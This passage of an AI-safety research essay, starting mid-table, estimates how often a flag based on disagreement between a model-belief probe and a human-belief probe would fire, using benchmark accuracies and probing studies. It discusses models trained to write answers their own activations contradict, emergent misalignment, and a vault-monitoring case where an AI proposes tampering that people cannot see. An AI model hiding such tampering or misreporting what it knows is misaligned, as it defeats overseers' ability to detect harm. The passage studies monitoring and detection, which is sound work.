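| 5% | 7% | 36% |
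| 3% | 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 83% |

Out of 10,000 questions, the weakest model produces 1,200 flags and the strongest produces 300. For each model, 250 of those flags are on questions where the model is right and people are wrong. The strongest model produces fewer flags because it makes fewer mistakes, but the system still withholds 250 of its correct answers.

If overseers always used the human answer when a question was flagged, they would be right 79% of the time with the weakest model in the table but only 17% of the time with the strongest, even though the human answers are equally good in both cases.

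The table assumes that b stays at 0.5% as the model improves, so people share half of the strongest model's errors. This could happen if the last errors to disappear are common misconceptions that the model learned from human text. If b instead shrinks in proportion to m, it falls to 0.05% for the strongest model. The pattern is then much the same, with a flag rate of 3.9% and people wrong in 76% of flags.

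The models in TheoPhysEval show how large the change can be on a single set of problems. GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, solved 21 of the 50 problems with web access, and Astra solved 49. Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of faulty expert solutions. If there were four, Astra would have disagreed with the original answer key on five problems and been right on four of them. GLM would have disagreed on about 30 and been right on at most four, or roughly one in eight.

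## How often would flags fire on questions experts cannot yet answer?

An open question has no answer key to audit. The closest substitute is a question whose answer the experts and models can't see yet, such as the result of a study they haven't read or of an election next month. Once the answer is known, their error rates give h and m from the four-cell table, and these set the lowest and highest possible flag rates.

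Knowing how often both sides erred on the same question would narrow that range, but researchers often don't report it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly criticizes work on AI forecasting for concentrating on accuracy and ignoring whether different models make the same errors. Most of the rates below are therefore calculated.

### Predicting neuroscience results

BrainBench tests whether people and models can predict what a neuroscience study found. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built 200 test cases from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience* (*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, 2024). For each one, a neuroscientist changed the results, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases", but kept the background and methods. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one. The 171 experts were right 63.4% of the time, and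 15 language models averaged 81.4%.

So people were wrong 36.6% of the time and models 18.6%, which puts the calculated flag rate between 18% and 55%, depending on how much their errors overlap. If the errors were independent, the rate would be 42%, and the model would be right in 72% of flagged cases. The model would be right in every flagged case at the lowest rate and in 66% of them at the highest, so abstaining would withhold a correct answer in about two-thirds of flagged cases or more.

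Luo and colleagues also ranked the cases by difficulty, once for people and once for each model, and compared the rankings, which gives a rough measure of the overlap. The correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) averaged 0.15 between a model and the experts and 0.75 between two models. Cases that the experts got wrong were only slightly more likely to be difficult for a model, which suggests a flag rate closer to 42% than to 18%.

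If Cohen's κ were also 0.15, the calculated rate would be 35%. But κ and a rank correlation are different statistics, and the experts' ranking was noisy because it was based on only 1,011 answers, or about five per case. That noise pulls the correlation toward zero.

The experts also answered alone, while informed human belief is closer to what a group of specialists would conclude. If five of these experts voted and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 74% of the time. I calculate that the flag rate would then be 35%, and the model would be right in 61% of flags. Experts who have read the same textbooks probably share errors, so a real vote would help less.

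Accuracy of 63% on a two-way choice could also mean that experts usually had no view. As an extreme case, suppose that each expert either knew the answer or guessed. They would have to know 26.8% of the answers and guess the other 73.2% to reach their score. Suppose also that the model is always confident and equally accurate on both kinds of question. The calculated flag rate then depends mostly on the rule:

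| Rule | Flag rate (calculated) | Model right, as a share of flags (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round each side to yes or no | 42% | 72% |
| Contradiction rule | 5% | 0% |
| Confidence-gap rule | 78% | 76% |

In this extreme case, every flag under the contradiction rule marks a model error. But the system would also endorse the model's answer wherever the experts were guessing, and about 19% of those answers would be wrong. Real experts don't divide neatly into those who know and those who guess. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with confidence for both people and models.

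A follow-up study suggests that experts' confidence is informative. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined the answers of people and models on 100 other BrainBench cases, giving more weight to confident answers. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models alone were more accurate than the people. Without the confidence weighting, adding a person did not reliably help. A confident expert's disagreement with a model may therefore deserve more attention than a hesitant expert's. But Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not the best at the task, because people have less to add to much stronger models.

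It is also unclear whether BrainBench measures what a model believes. Luo and colleagues calculated the probability that each model gave to the words of the two abstracts and counted the more probable text as its choice, rather than asking the model which abstract was real. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test. A model could do well by learning which words tend to occur together in neuroscience papers, without representing either finding as true. The "correct" answer is also only what the real abstract reported, which later studies might fail to replicate.

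### Newer science tests

BrainBench tested models such as Llama 2, which are now several generations old, so its 81.4% is out of date. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers more of science, with 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 14% to 26% of them correctly, and experts about 20%.

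Many of these questions ask for a number or an explanation, so two wrong answers can easily differ. For the best model, the calculated flag rate could be anywhere from 6% to 100%, a range too wide to be very informative. If errors were independent and the two sides never gave the same wrong answer, the calculated flag rate would be 95%, and the model would be right on only 22% of the flagged questions, also by calculation. Abstaining here would mostly withhold wrong answers, whereas on BrainBench it mostly withholds correct ones.

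Sehwag and colleagues also asked experts and models to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. If a model-belief feature were as badly calibrated as these written ratings, a confidence cutoff would do little to remove its errors. An internal signal might be better calibrated, as the probabilities in BrainBench were.

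Experts still lead on some tasks. *Edustories* (2026) asked people and models to predict how real classroom interventions turned out. Individual experts were right 57.3% to 64.2% of the time, and models 45.7% to 58.0%. If the best expert and the best model, Qwen-3-30B, made independent errors, we calculate that only the model would be wrong on 27% of cases and only the expert on 21%. Abstaining on these cases would withhold more wrong model answers than correct ones. Experts often predicted short-term success for interventions that failed, while models struggled to tell short-term from long-term success.

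### Predicting which research idea works

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model can predict the results of AI research. The model was given two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and had to pick the one that did better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. On 45 pairs about language models, the system was right 64.4% of the time. A majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

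The calculated flag rate is between 16% and 87%, and is 50% if errors are independent. We can infer very little about the experts from the 50% rate, because replacing them with coin flips would produce the same rate.

The specialists had little consensus. On average, each agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time; by calculation, five people answering by coin flip would do so 68.8% of the time. An accurate human-belief feature would probably be near 50% on many of these pairs, and the contradiction rule would then rarely fire.

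When the specialists did lean the same way, a shared bias could mislead them. Wen, Si and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had performed worse. The complexity often fooled the experts but not the system. Such a bias could produce confident contradictions in which the model is right.

The comparison is small, with the system right on 29 pairs and the majority on 22. Choosing the most accurate specialist on each topic after the fact raises the human score to 60.0%. The calculated disagreement rate would then range from 4% to 76%, and would be 47% if the system's errors and the specialists' were independent.

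GPT-4.1 was right on only 51.9% of the full set of 1,585 pairs before fine-tuning, and on 77% afterwards. The original model may have lacked a useful signal about which ideas work, or it may have had one that didn't show in its written answers. A flag rule based on the original model's activations would behave very differently in these two cases.

These models are also dated. *TasteVal* (2026) describes a newer test, in which a model predicts the score of an AI experiment from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. That test doesn't give a flag rate for yes/no questions, because the model predicts a score instead of choosing between two ideas.

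### Guessing an author's gender

The gap between people and models is wider on a task that few people practice. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) paired blog posts by a man and a woman and asked which the man had written. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test examples. A model reached 80% after training on labels it had generated itself, which the method chose to be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions.

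The calculated flag rate is between 20% and 60%. If errors were independent, the rate would be 44%, and the model would be right in 73% of flagged cases.

This task also shows how human labels can hide a model's ability. The annotators were right on only 53.8% of the examples meant to guide the model, and when Wen, Ankner and colleagues used those labels, the model did not reach its full accuracy. If overseers had trusted these labels, a strict filter would have rejected an accurate feature on almost half the examples. But the annotators were not experts in attributing texts, so their 60% is a weak estimate of what informed people could do.

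### Forecasting future events

The people in the comparisons above mostly answered quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a more demanding human benchmark. Since 2024 it has compared AI bots with teams of its best human forecasters, called Pros, who have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in the latest round the Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

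On a yes/no question, the score is 100 × ln(B/P), where B and P are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that happened. Two teams can have equal average scores and still disagree often, so the average doesn't give a flag rate. The spread of the scores does limit it, however. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, covers the spring round, in which both teams answered 99 questions, 63 of them yes/no. The following steps are calculations from the figures for that round:

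1. Under the contradiction rule with a 90% cutoff, one team must be above 90% and the other below 10%. Whatever happens, that question scores at least 220 points in one direction or the other.
2. The average score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. For 99 questions, this implies a standard deviation of about 18 points.
3. A single score of 220 points would push the standard deviation to at least 22.

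So the two teams never confidently contradicted each other on the yes/no questions. By the same reasoning, one team was above 75% and the other below 25% on at most two of them. The standard deviation was about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the forecasts seem to have moved closer together as the bots improved.

The confidence-gap rule could still fire often. If one team gives an event a 95% chance, the other gives it 85%, and it happens, the score is only plus or minus 11 points. Many such gaps could fall within the measured spread.

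This does not show that people and models rarely disagree on hard questions. Future events are partly random, so a good forecaster often avoids extreme probabilities. Both teams can also read the same news. On ForecastBench, another forecasting test, the sources are even more closely linked. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested so far has demonstrably beaten it. Forecasters who start from the same price are likely to share its errors.

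ForecastBench also supports the claim that models have caught up with people, but it can't provide a disagreement rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in July 2026. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that the newest models have answered none of the same questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses a frozen human baseline. The company has a commercial interest in that objection, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats.

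### Chess moves

In chess, researchers have directly measured disagreement between Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players, and Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches for the best move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained the Maia networks on millions of online games, each to predict the move that a player at a given skill level would make. Maia loosely resembles a human-belief feature, and Stockfish loosely resembles a model-belief feature.

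McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared the models' choices in millions of positions. The strongest version of Stockfish they tested agreed with the Maia networks on 42% to 46% of moves, so a system that flagged every difference would abstain in 54% to 58% of positions.

But chess engines also differ from each other. The same version of Stockfish disagreed with the strongest version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, on 53% of moves. Leela disagreed with the Maia network for the strongest players on only 37%. Most positions have more than one move worth considering, so two players can choose differently without either making a mistake. A yes/no question about truth has only one correct answer, so the chess rates can't substitute for flag rates.

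The more useful question is how often the difference matters. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They collected 182 million blunders for training but discarded most other moves to balance the data, so this count doesn't show what share of human moves are blunders. Even rare differences could matter. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that a little well-timed help from an engine can have a disproportionate effect on a game.

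A system might be able to predict which differences have serious consequences. A network given the chess position, the players' ratings and the clock was 71.7% accurate at predicting whether the next move would be a blunder, compared with 50% for guessing. If something similar worked for factual questions, overseers could review the most consequential flags first.

Maia also shows how hard it is to define a human-belief feature. The Maia networks for the weakest and strongest players disagreed on 35% of moves. At best, a Maia network predicted the actual human move 52.9% of the time. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a successor that predicts better for most kinds of move, good and bad. Still, errors in modelling people could cause part of any measured disagreement between a human-belief feature and a model-belief feature.

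### What these tasks leave out

These tests all compare people's answers with a model's answers, or with the text to which the model gave higher probability, and none of them measures a candidate truth feature. A human-belief feature would be the model's own estimate of what informed people think. That estimate might be less accurate than asking experts, as Maia's errors suggest, or more accurate, because a model trained on a field's literature could represent the field's considered view better than five volunteers can express it. The specialists who compared research ideas spent about nine minutes on each pair. With more time, they might have moved closer to the model's answers, which would lower the flag rate.

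A bigger problem is that researchers can only score questions with accessible answers, while people would most want a superhuman model for questions that may stay open for years. Models also learn from questions with known answers. Feedback on 6,000 past comparisons raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from near chance to 77%, but no such feedback exists for kinds of questions nobody has ever resolved. The model could be wrong more often on those questions, and a larger share of flags would then mark its errors. Alexander (2026) raises the same concern about forecasting in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He thinks that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how its performance declines on less conventional ones.

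The table below gives the calculated rates for tasks that report accuracy for both sides. For questions with two possible answers, the independent rates run from 42% to 50%, close to the 39% in the earlier frontier example. Much of this similarity comes from the arithmetic. If people are right 63.4% of the time, as on BrainBench, any model that does no worse than guessing and errs independently will disagree with them on 37% to 50% of questions. A perfect model would disagree on 37%, the questions people get wrong, and abstaining on those questions would always withhold a correct answer.

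The questions in the last two rows have more than two possible answers, so people and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. The independent rates for these rows are ranges because, when both are wrong, they might always choose the same wrong answer or never do so.

| Task | People right | Model right | Lowest flag rate (calculated) | Highest flag rate (calculated) | Rate if errors are independent (calculated) |
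| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroscience results (BrainBench) | 63.4% | 81.4% | 18% | 55% | 42% |
| AI research ideas, majority of five experts | 48.9% | 64.4% | 16% | 87% | 50% |
| AI research ideas, best expert on each topic | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4% | 76% | 47% |
| Author's gender | 60% | 80% | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| Classroom outcomes, best expert and best model | 64.2% | 58.0% | 6% | 78% | 48% to 63% |
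| Natural-science experiments, best model | about 20% | 26% | 6% | 100% | 36% to 95% |

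## Do language models contain separate features for truth and for human belief?

The flag rates calculated so far assume that a model contains exactly two candidate truth features, one for its own belief and one for informed human belief, and that a probe reads each perfectly. If the model-belief feature is missing, the system misses questions it should flag. If the trusted labels fail to rule out other features, the system flags questions on which people and the model agree. Nobody appears to have tested the assumption directly, but several experiments provide evidence about parts of it.

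### How many truth-like features are there?

Burns expected two to eight candidates, reasoning that only a few points of view help a model on almost any page of text. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disagree in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They argue that a model can represent a great many features, and that superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people all help predict internet text. These beliefs also pass a consistency check, since someone who accepts a statement usually rejects its negation.

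They also prove that many features other than beliefs can pass the check in contrast-consistent search. Suppose someone flips a coin for each question and records the result as "yes" or "no". A probe could give the recorded answer a probability of 1 and the opposite answer a probability of 0. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term of the search's formula is zero. One of them is 0, so the second term is zero as well. The probe gets a perfect score without any information about truth. There are about 10³⁰ ways to answer 100 yes/no questions, and each has a perfect probe.

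The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express all of these patterns, or that a search would find them. Farquhar and colleagues say that what a search finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimization method, and isn't guaranteed to be knowledge.

One of their experiments shows how an opinion can displace the intended feature. They gave movie reviews to Chinchilla, a very old 70-billion-parameter model, and searched its activations, without using labels, for a feature that tracked whether each review was positive. This worked well. Then they added a line to each prompt saying that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. The same methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did poorly on the reviews. A plot of the activations showed groups for Alice's opinion and, within them, less prominent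 groups for the review itself, so the model had represented both and the search had found the more prominent one.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may not have tracked anyone's belief. Each test statement ended in "positive" or "negative", so the probe could have detected whether that word matched the one in the line about Alice. They also looked for a case where the search clearly recovered a political group's mistaken beliefs, but found only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. They suspected, among other explanations, that the model was too weak or that their code had a bug.

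The two sides are partly counting different things. Burns counts features that a model computes on nearly every question, while Farquhar and his coauthors count features that it could compute if the prompt called for them. A system that always used a plain prompt that didn't mention Alice might therefore have few candidates, but someone would have to choose that prompt. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the label-free methods became more accurate when Farquhar and his colleagues added an instruction to read each question literally. If small changes like this affect which feature a search finds, they could also affect which features become candidates.

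### Models trained to give two answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose knowledge and written answers were meant to differ. They fine-tuned eight models on twelve kinds of question. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

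They then trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model outputs the correct answer, and applied them to Bob's prompts, where its output differs from the correct answer. Probes on the middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer when the model wrote Bob's answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

In a harder test, probes trained only on Alice's easy questions were applied to Bob's hard ones. The best method's AUROC was 0.79, which covers 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 (probes trained to give Bob's answers) and a ceiling of 0.87 (probes trained and tested on truthful prompts). More capable models did better on this test, which is encouraging because the largest had only 12 billion parameters.

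In later layers, however, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. The same labels and training method therefore produced two different candidate truth features, depending on the layer. A rule that flagged disagreements between a middle-layer probe and a late-layer probe would flag many of Bob's prompts. Those flags would be useful because the model was writing answers that its own activations contradicted.

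Mallen and colleagues built a detector that works similarly. They recorded the scores of probes from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the scores were on new questions. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without using any examples of Bob's behavior or information about which layer was right.

These experiments separate the correct answer from the model's output, but they don't separate the model's belief from informed human belief. People know the answers to these questions, so a human-belief feature would have given the same readings as the successful probes. Bob's mistakes are also much simpler than those of informed people. They follow rules that the researchers chose and trained into the model.

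### Beliefs from a past era

Discredited scientific theories are closer to the case of interest, because informed people believed them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared two kinds of false claim. The first kind was widely believed in a historical figure's time. For example, Charles Darwin would probably have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The second kind covered matching topics, but the same figure would have rejected it. The study used 120 claims of each kind for each of 15 characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler.

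A truth probe trained on ordinary true and false statements gave an average score of +0.41 to claims that were accepted in the past and are still true. False claims that were once believed averaged −1.10 and those that were always rejected averaged −0.97, so past belief didn't raise the scores of false claims.

A second probe, trained to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart, was 95.2% accurate. Sturgeon and colleagues compared it with the truth probe by calculating the cosine similarity of the two probes' directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was −0.003, no further from zero than one would expect for two random directions. The model's activations therefore contain information about whether people once believed a claim, and this information is almost entirely separate from what the truth probe measures.

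The near-zero similarity is less surprising than it looks because every claim in the comparison was false, so information about truth would not have helped the second probe. That probe may also have detected something other than belief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the claims, and it was instructed to use superseded theories and medical errors for the once-believed ones and fabricated historical events, among other things, for the rejected ones. A probe could do well by detecting that difference in content.

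Even if the second probe does read past belief, a past era's belief is only a stand-in for today's informed belief, for several reasons:

- People now know that there is no aether, so trusted labels would remove a feature that followed Victorian belief. They have no such labels for their current mistakes. (This is also why old beliefs are a possible source of labels for recovering flagged answers.)
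- Training text describes the aether as something people used to believe. Current beliefs mostly appear as plain facts, so a model might store "people once thought this" without storing "people think this now" separately from "this is true".
- The truth probe learned from today's labels, and informed people today also reject the aether. Its low scores are what a human-belief feature would give, which is the perfect aliasing problem again.

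A 2024 paper by Zhu, Zhang and Wang, cited by Sturgeon and colleagues, found linear representations of both a model's own beliefs and those of others. This is some evidence that models have features for what others believe, but it doesn't show how many of those features would match the truth on every question people can check.

The main experiment tested whether a model that plays a historical character comes to represent the character's beliefs as true. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the scores of falsehoods people once believed by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When the researchers challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it defended just 14% of these claims. This kind of role-play would change a model's written answers without causing many new flags.

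The effect was larger for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. False statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and the model defended 56% of its false claims. The truth direction also moved, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the directions before and after training. A list of candidates compiled for one version of a model may therefore need rebuilding after further training.

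### When another feature is more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues studied distracting features again, with newer models, more realistic material and more methods. In one test, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school-level word problem. The researchers then added a line saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually moved accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that agreement with a person is more prominent in the model than grammar.

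The professor in this test was right only half the time, so a few correct labels would be enough to detect a probe that tracked his opinions instead of the truth. A probe that tracked the beliefs of informed people would be much harder to detect, because they are right about nearly everything that anyone can check.

The fact-checked political claims described earlier come from the LIAR dataset, in which factual correctness and political stance are uncorrelated. Nearly every method followed stance, whether the prompt was about stance or correctness.

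One of those methods was a probe trained on correctly labeled number comparisons, but it still followed the wrong feature in another subject. If a flag system filtered its candidates using only arithmetic, a probe like this could pass the filter. On political claims, a candidate that followed only stance would then disagree with a correct shared answer about half the time. The trusted labels therefore need to cover the subjects on which people will use the system.

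The researchers' third test bears directly on questions without a known answer. They mixed mathematics solutions, which are right or wrong, with normative political claims, which have no factual answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μM − μP)²],

where M is the set of scores on mathematics, P is the set of scores on politics, Var is the variance and μ the average. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have identical distributions. It approaches 100% if the political scores cluster tightly around the average mathematics score.

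Every label-free method and every method trained on easy labels scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the two averages were equal, a value below 60% would mean that the political scores had more than 82% of the standard deviation of the mathematics scores. The methods' scores varied nearly as much on politics as on arithmetic, although some methods gave the two datasets different average scores, which also lowers the measure.

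Contrast-consistent search trains a probe with a loss function that favors confident answers, even to questions that have no answer. For such a question, the probe should assign 0.5 to both "yes" and "no", but doing so gives a loss of 0.25. Assigning 1 to either answer and 0 to the other gives a loss of zero.

Overconfidence of this kind would undermine both flag rules. Suppose the human-belief probe gave confident but arbitrary answers to the 60 of the earlier 100 frontier questions on which experts had no view. Both rules would then flag about 38 questions, the same number as when the system rounds each feature to yes or no. The contradiction rule would raise 30 needless flags, and the confidence-gap rule would miss 30 questions on which experts had no view. Burns's test would also fail, because the human-belief feature would never appear to drop to "don't know".

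Normative claims differ from open scientific questions, and the researchers concede that the mixture is unrealistic. The probe in their example of good performance learned from labels that included a target of 0.5 for normative claims. The activations therefore seem to contain the information needed to recognize such claims, but the other methods didn't extract it.

Canavan and colleagues tried to get better results by adding up the scores of as many as 256 probes, weighting each probe by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on easy questions. Only the ensembles built from the directions in which activations vary most resisted political stance on LIAR, and no ensemble did well on every test. Adding up scores also hides disagreement, because when most probes are wrong, their scores outweigh the rest. A flag rule applied to the same 256 probes would be too sensitive to disagreement,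 because one probe that differs from the others is enough to trigger a flag.

### A signal for "neither true nor false"

Most truth probes have only two possible answers, so they place every statement somewhere between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether models also represent a third possibility. They wrote statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some true, some false and some about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned anything about Staakess, so it should represent the statement as neither true nor false.

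They trained three probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined them. They studied 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and found a "neither" signal distinct from the other two. The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites. The pair scored 1.93 on a measure of how many independent directions it covers, where 1 means a single axis and 2 is the maximum. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false, even with a calibration step that allowed them to answer "neither".

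The new probe's "true" direction also affected what the models wrote. When the researchers pushed activations along it, the probability of the correct word changed more than the probability of a random word, and this difference was almost three times as large as with the simplest two-way probe. This makes it less likely that the direction is a by-product that the models never use.

In a flag system, a "neither" reading could identify questions on which the model has no information. When experts are confident and the model isn't, the confidence-gap rule raises a flag, but if the reading is "neither", the overseers can use the experts' answer without losing any discovery by the model. A two-way probe might instead give a confident wrong reading there and produce a false contradiction.

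It is unclear whether the signal would appear on frontier questions. The probe may partly detect unfamiliar words, such as the invented name "Staakess." An open conjecture in geometry uses familiar words, but the model lacks a proof. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say researchers should check their invented statements against more natural examples of missing knowledge. The signal also concerns what the model knows, whereas Burns's test needs the human-belief feature to show what people don't know. The paper also warns that a probe trained on labels from human databases, as this one was, may learn people's labelling choices instead of the model's own knowledge.

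### What stray candidates do to the flag rate

Suppose that people and the model agree on a question, and that the list also contains n stray candidates. Each stray departs from the shared answer on a share d of such questions, independently of the others. The chance that all of them match the shared answer is (1 − d)ⁿ, so

needless flag rate = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

With ten strays and a d of 5%, the rate is 40%. The table gives other cases. Burns's list of eight candidates would contain six strays, and his largest case, with 1,024 candidates, would contain 1,022.

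| Stray candidates | Each departs on 0.1% | Each departs on 1% | Each departs on 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.6% | 5.9% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 1,022 | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Burns wanted to choose one feature, and a list of 1,024 is manageable for that because ten yes/no distinctions that each halve the list leave only one. Under the flag rule, all 1,024 features remain, so any one of them can trigger a flag.

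Real strays probably wouldn't depart independently. For ten strays with a d of 5%, the needless flag rate would be 5% if they all departed on the same questions and 50% if no two ever departed on the same question.

Adding ten independent stray features to the earlier illustrative cases raises the flag rate from 3% to 42% on settled questions and from 39% to 63% on frontier questions. This reduces the ratio of the frontier rate to the settled rate from 13 to 1.5. On settled questions, people were wrong in 83% of the flagged cases before the strays were added. Afterward, people are wrong and the model is right in only 6% of them. In nearly all the rest, people and the model are both right, so abstaining withholds a correct answer.

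Trusted labels can remove many strays. A stray that is wrong on 5% of labelled questions has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of matching 200 labels in a row. But in the settled case, the model-belief feature is wrong on about 0.5% of correctly labelled questions, so a filter that requires all 200 matches would discard it 64% of the time.

Using more labels and tolerating some mismatches solves this particular problem. A filter that used 1,000 labels and allowed up to 20 mismatches would remove almost every stray of this kind and almost always keep the model-belief feature. The remaining strays would be those that match people's labels and diverge only on questions nobody can check. Ten of these would leave the flag rate at 3% on settled questions but raise it to 63% on frontier questions. Overseers can notice too many flags on settled questions and shorten the list, but they would have no easy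 way to tell needless flags from real disagreement on frontier questions.

### What happens if the model-belief feature is missing?

Burns guessed in 2022 that language models of the time might represent only something like "what a human would say". He expected a separate feature for the model's own view to appear in later, superhuman models. Since then, models have produced results that experts didn't expect, such as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, so some models must be able to reach conclusions that differ from informed human belief.

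Behavioral evidence also suggests that capable models have something like beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. But they worked from outputs, so the result doesn't show that a probe could find the belief in the activations. A model that believed exactly what informed people believe could also pass their test.

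The timing of the probe may also matter, because a model that solves a problem through a long written argument may not represent the answer when it first reads the question. A probe applied then might find only what mathematicians expect about a conjecture, even if the model could disprove it an hour later.

If the list contains only the human-belief feature, no other feature can disagree with it, so the system never flags a question. In the illustrative frontier case, people are wrong on 40% of questions, so 40% of the system's answers would be wrong. If the list also contained the truth feature, the system would flag 39% of the questions, and 13% of its answers to the rest would be wrong.

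A complete absence of flags might at least make overseers suspicious. But suppose the list contains the human-belief feature and ten strays that each disagree with it at random on 5% of questions. The system flags 40% of the frontier questions, almost the same rate as the clean pair. The strays disagree with the human-belief feature just as often when people are right as when they are wrong, so 40% of the remaining answers are still wrong. Overseers can't tell from the flag rate alone whether they have this system or the clean pair.

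## Which harmful errors would abstaining prevent?

Even with a good list of candidates, the value of a flag depends on why someone asked the question. In monitoring, people ask questions like "Is this plan safe?" or "Is the camera showing what is there?" to find out whether something is wrong, so a flag gives them the warning they wanted. In extraction, people want an answer they don't have, such as whether a conjecture is true, and they still don't have it after a flag.

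### A flag as an alarm

In the SmartVault monitoring problem, a disagreement flag would fire when the diamond appears only in the video, because the human simulator and the direct translator then give opposite answers. A table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows this disagreement.

People can act on the flag without knowing how the tampering worked because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a "no" would be enough to reject a plan. This matters because a reviewer who watches the predicted video again will still see nothing wrong. Rejecting the plan prevents the harm, and the AI can carry out another of the many plans it considers.

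Suppose the AI proposes 10,000 plans, and 10 of them involve tampering that people can't see. The human-belief feature rates all 10,000 as safe. The model-belief feature correctly rates those 10 as unsafe, but also wrongly rates 0.5% of the other 9,990 as unsafe, or about 50 plans. The system then flags about 60 plans, or 0.6% of the total, and about one in six of the flagged plans involves tampering.

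If the overseers trusted the human-belief feature instead, they would miss all 10. If they trusted the model-belief feature, they would block the same 60 plans as the flag rule, but they would have to know which feature that was. Picking one by coin toss would give them a 50% chance of missing all 10.

The share of flags that are real depends on how common tampering is. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because of deliberate tests, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. The monitor reads transcripts and may have missed cases, but its alert rate was below 1 in 10,000. If hidden tampering were as rare as 1 in 10,000, only one in 51 of the vault system's flags would be real.

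The false-alarm rate can also change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates to a model shifted the false-alarm rate of a probe with a fixed threshold but changed its AUROC little. Resetting the threshold using harmless examples brought the rate back to its target. If the vault probe's false-alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 1%, the system would raise about 110 flags, and one in 11 would be real.

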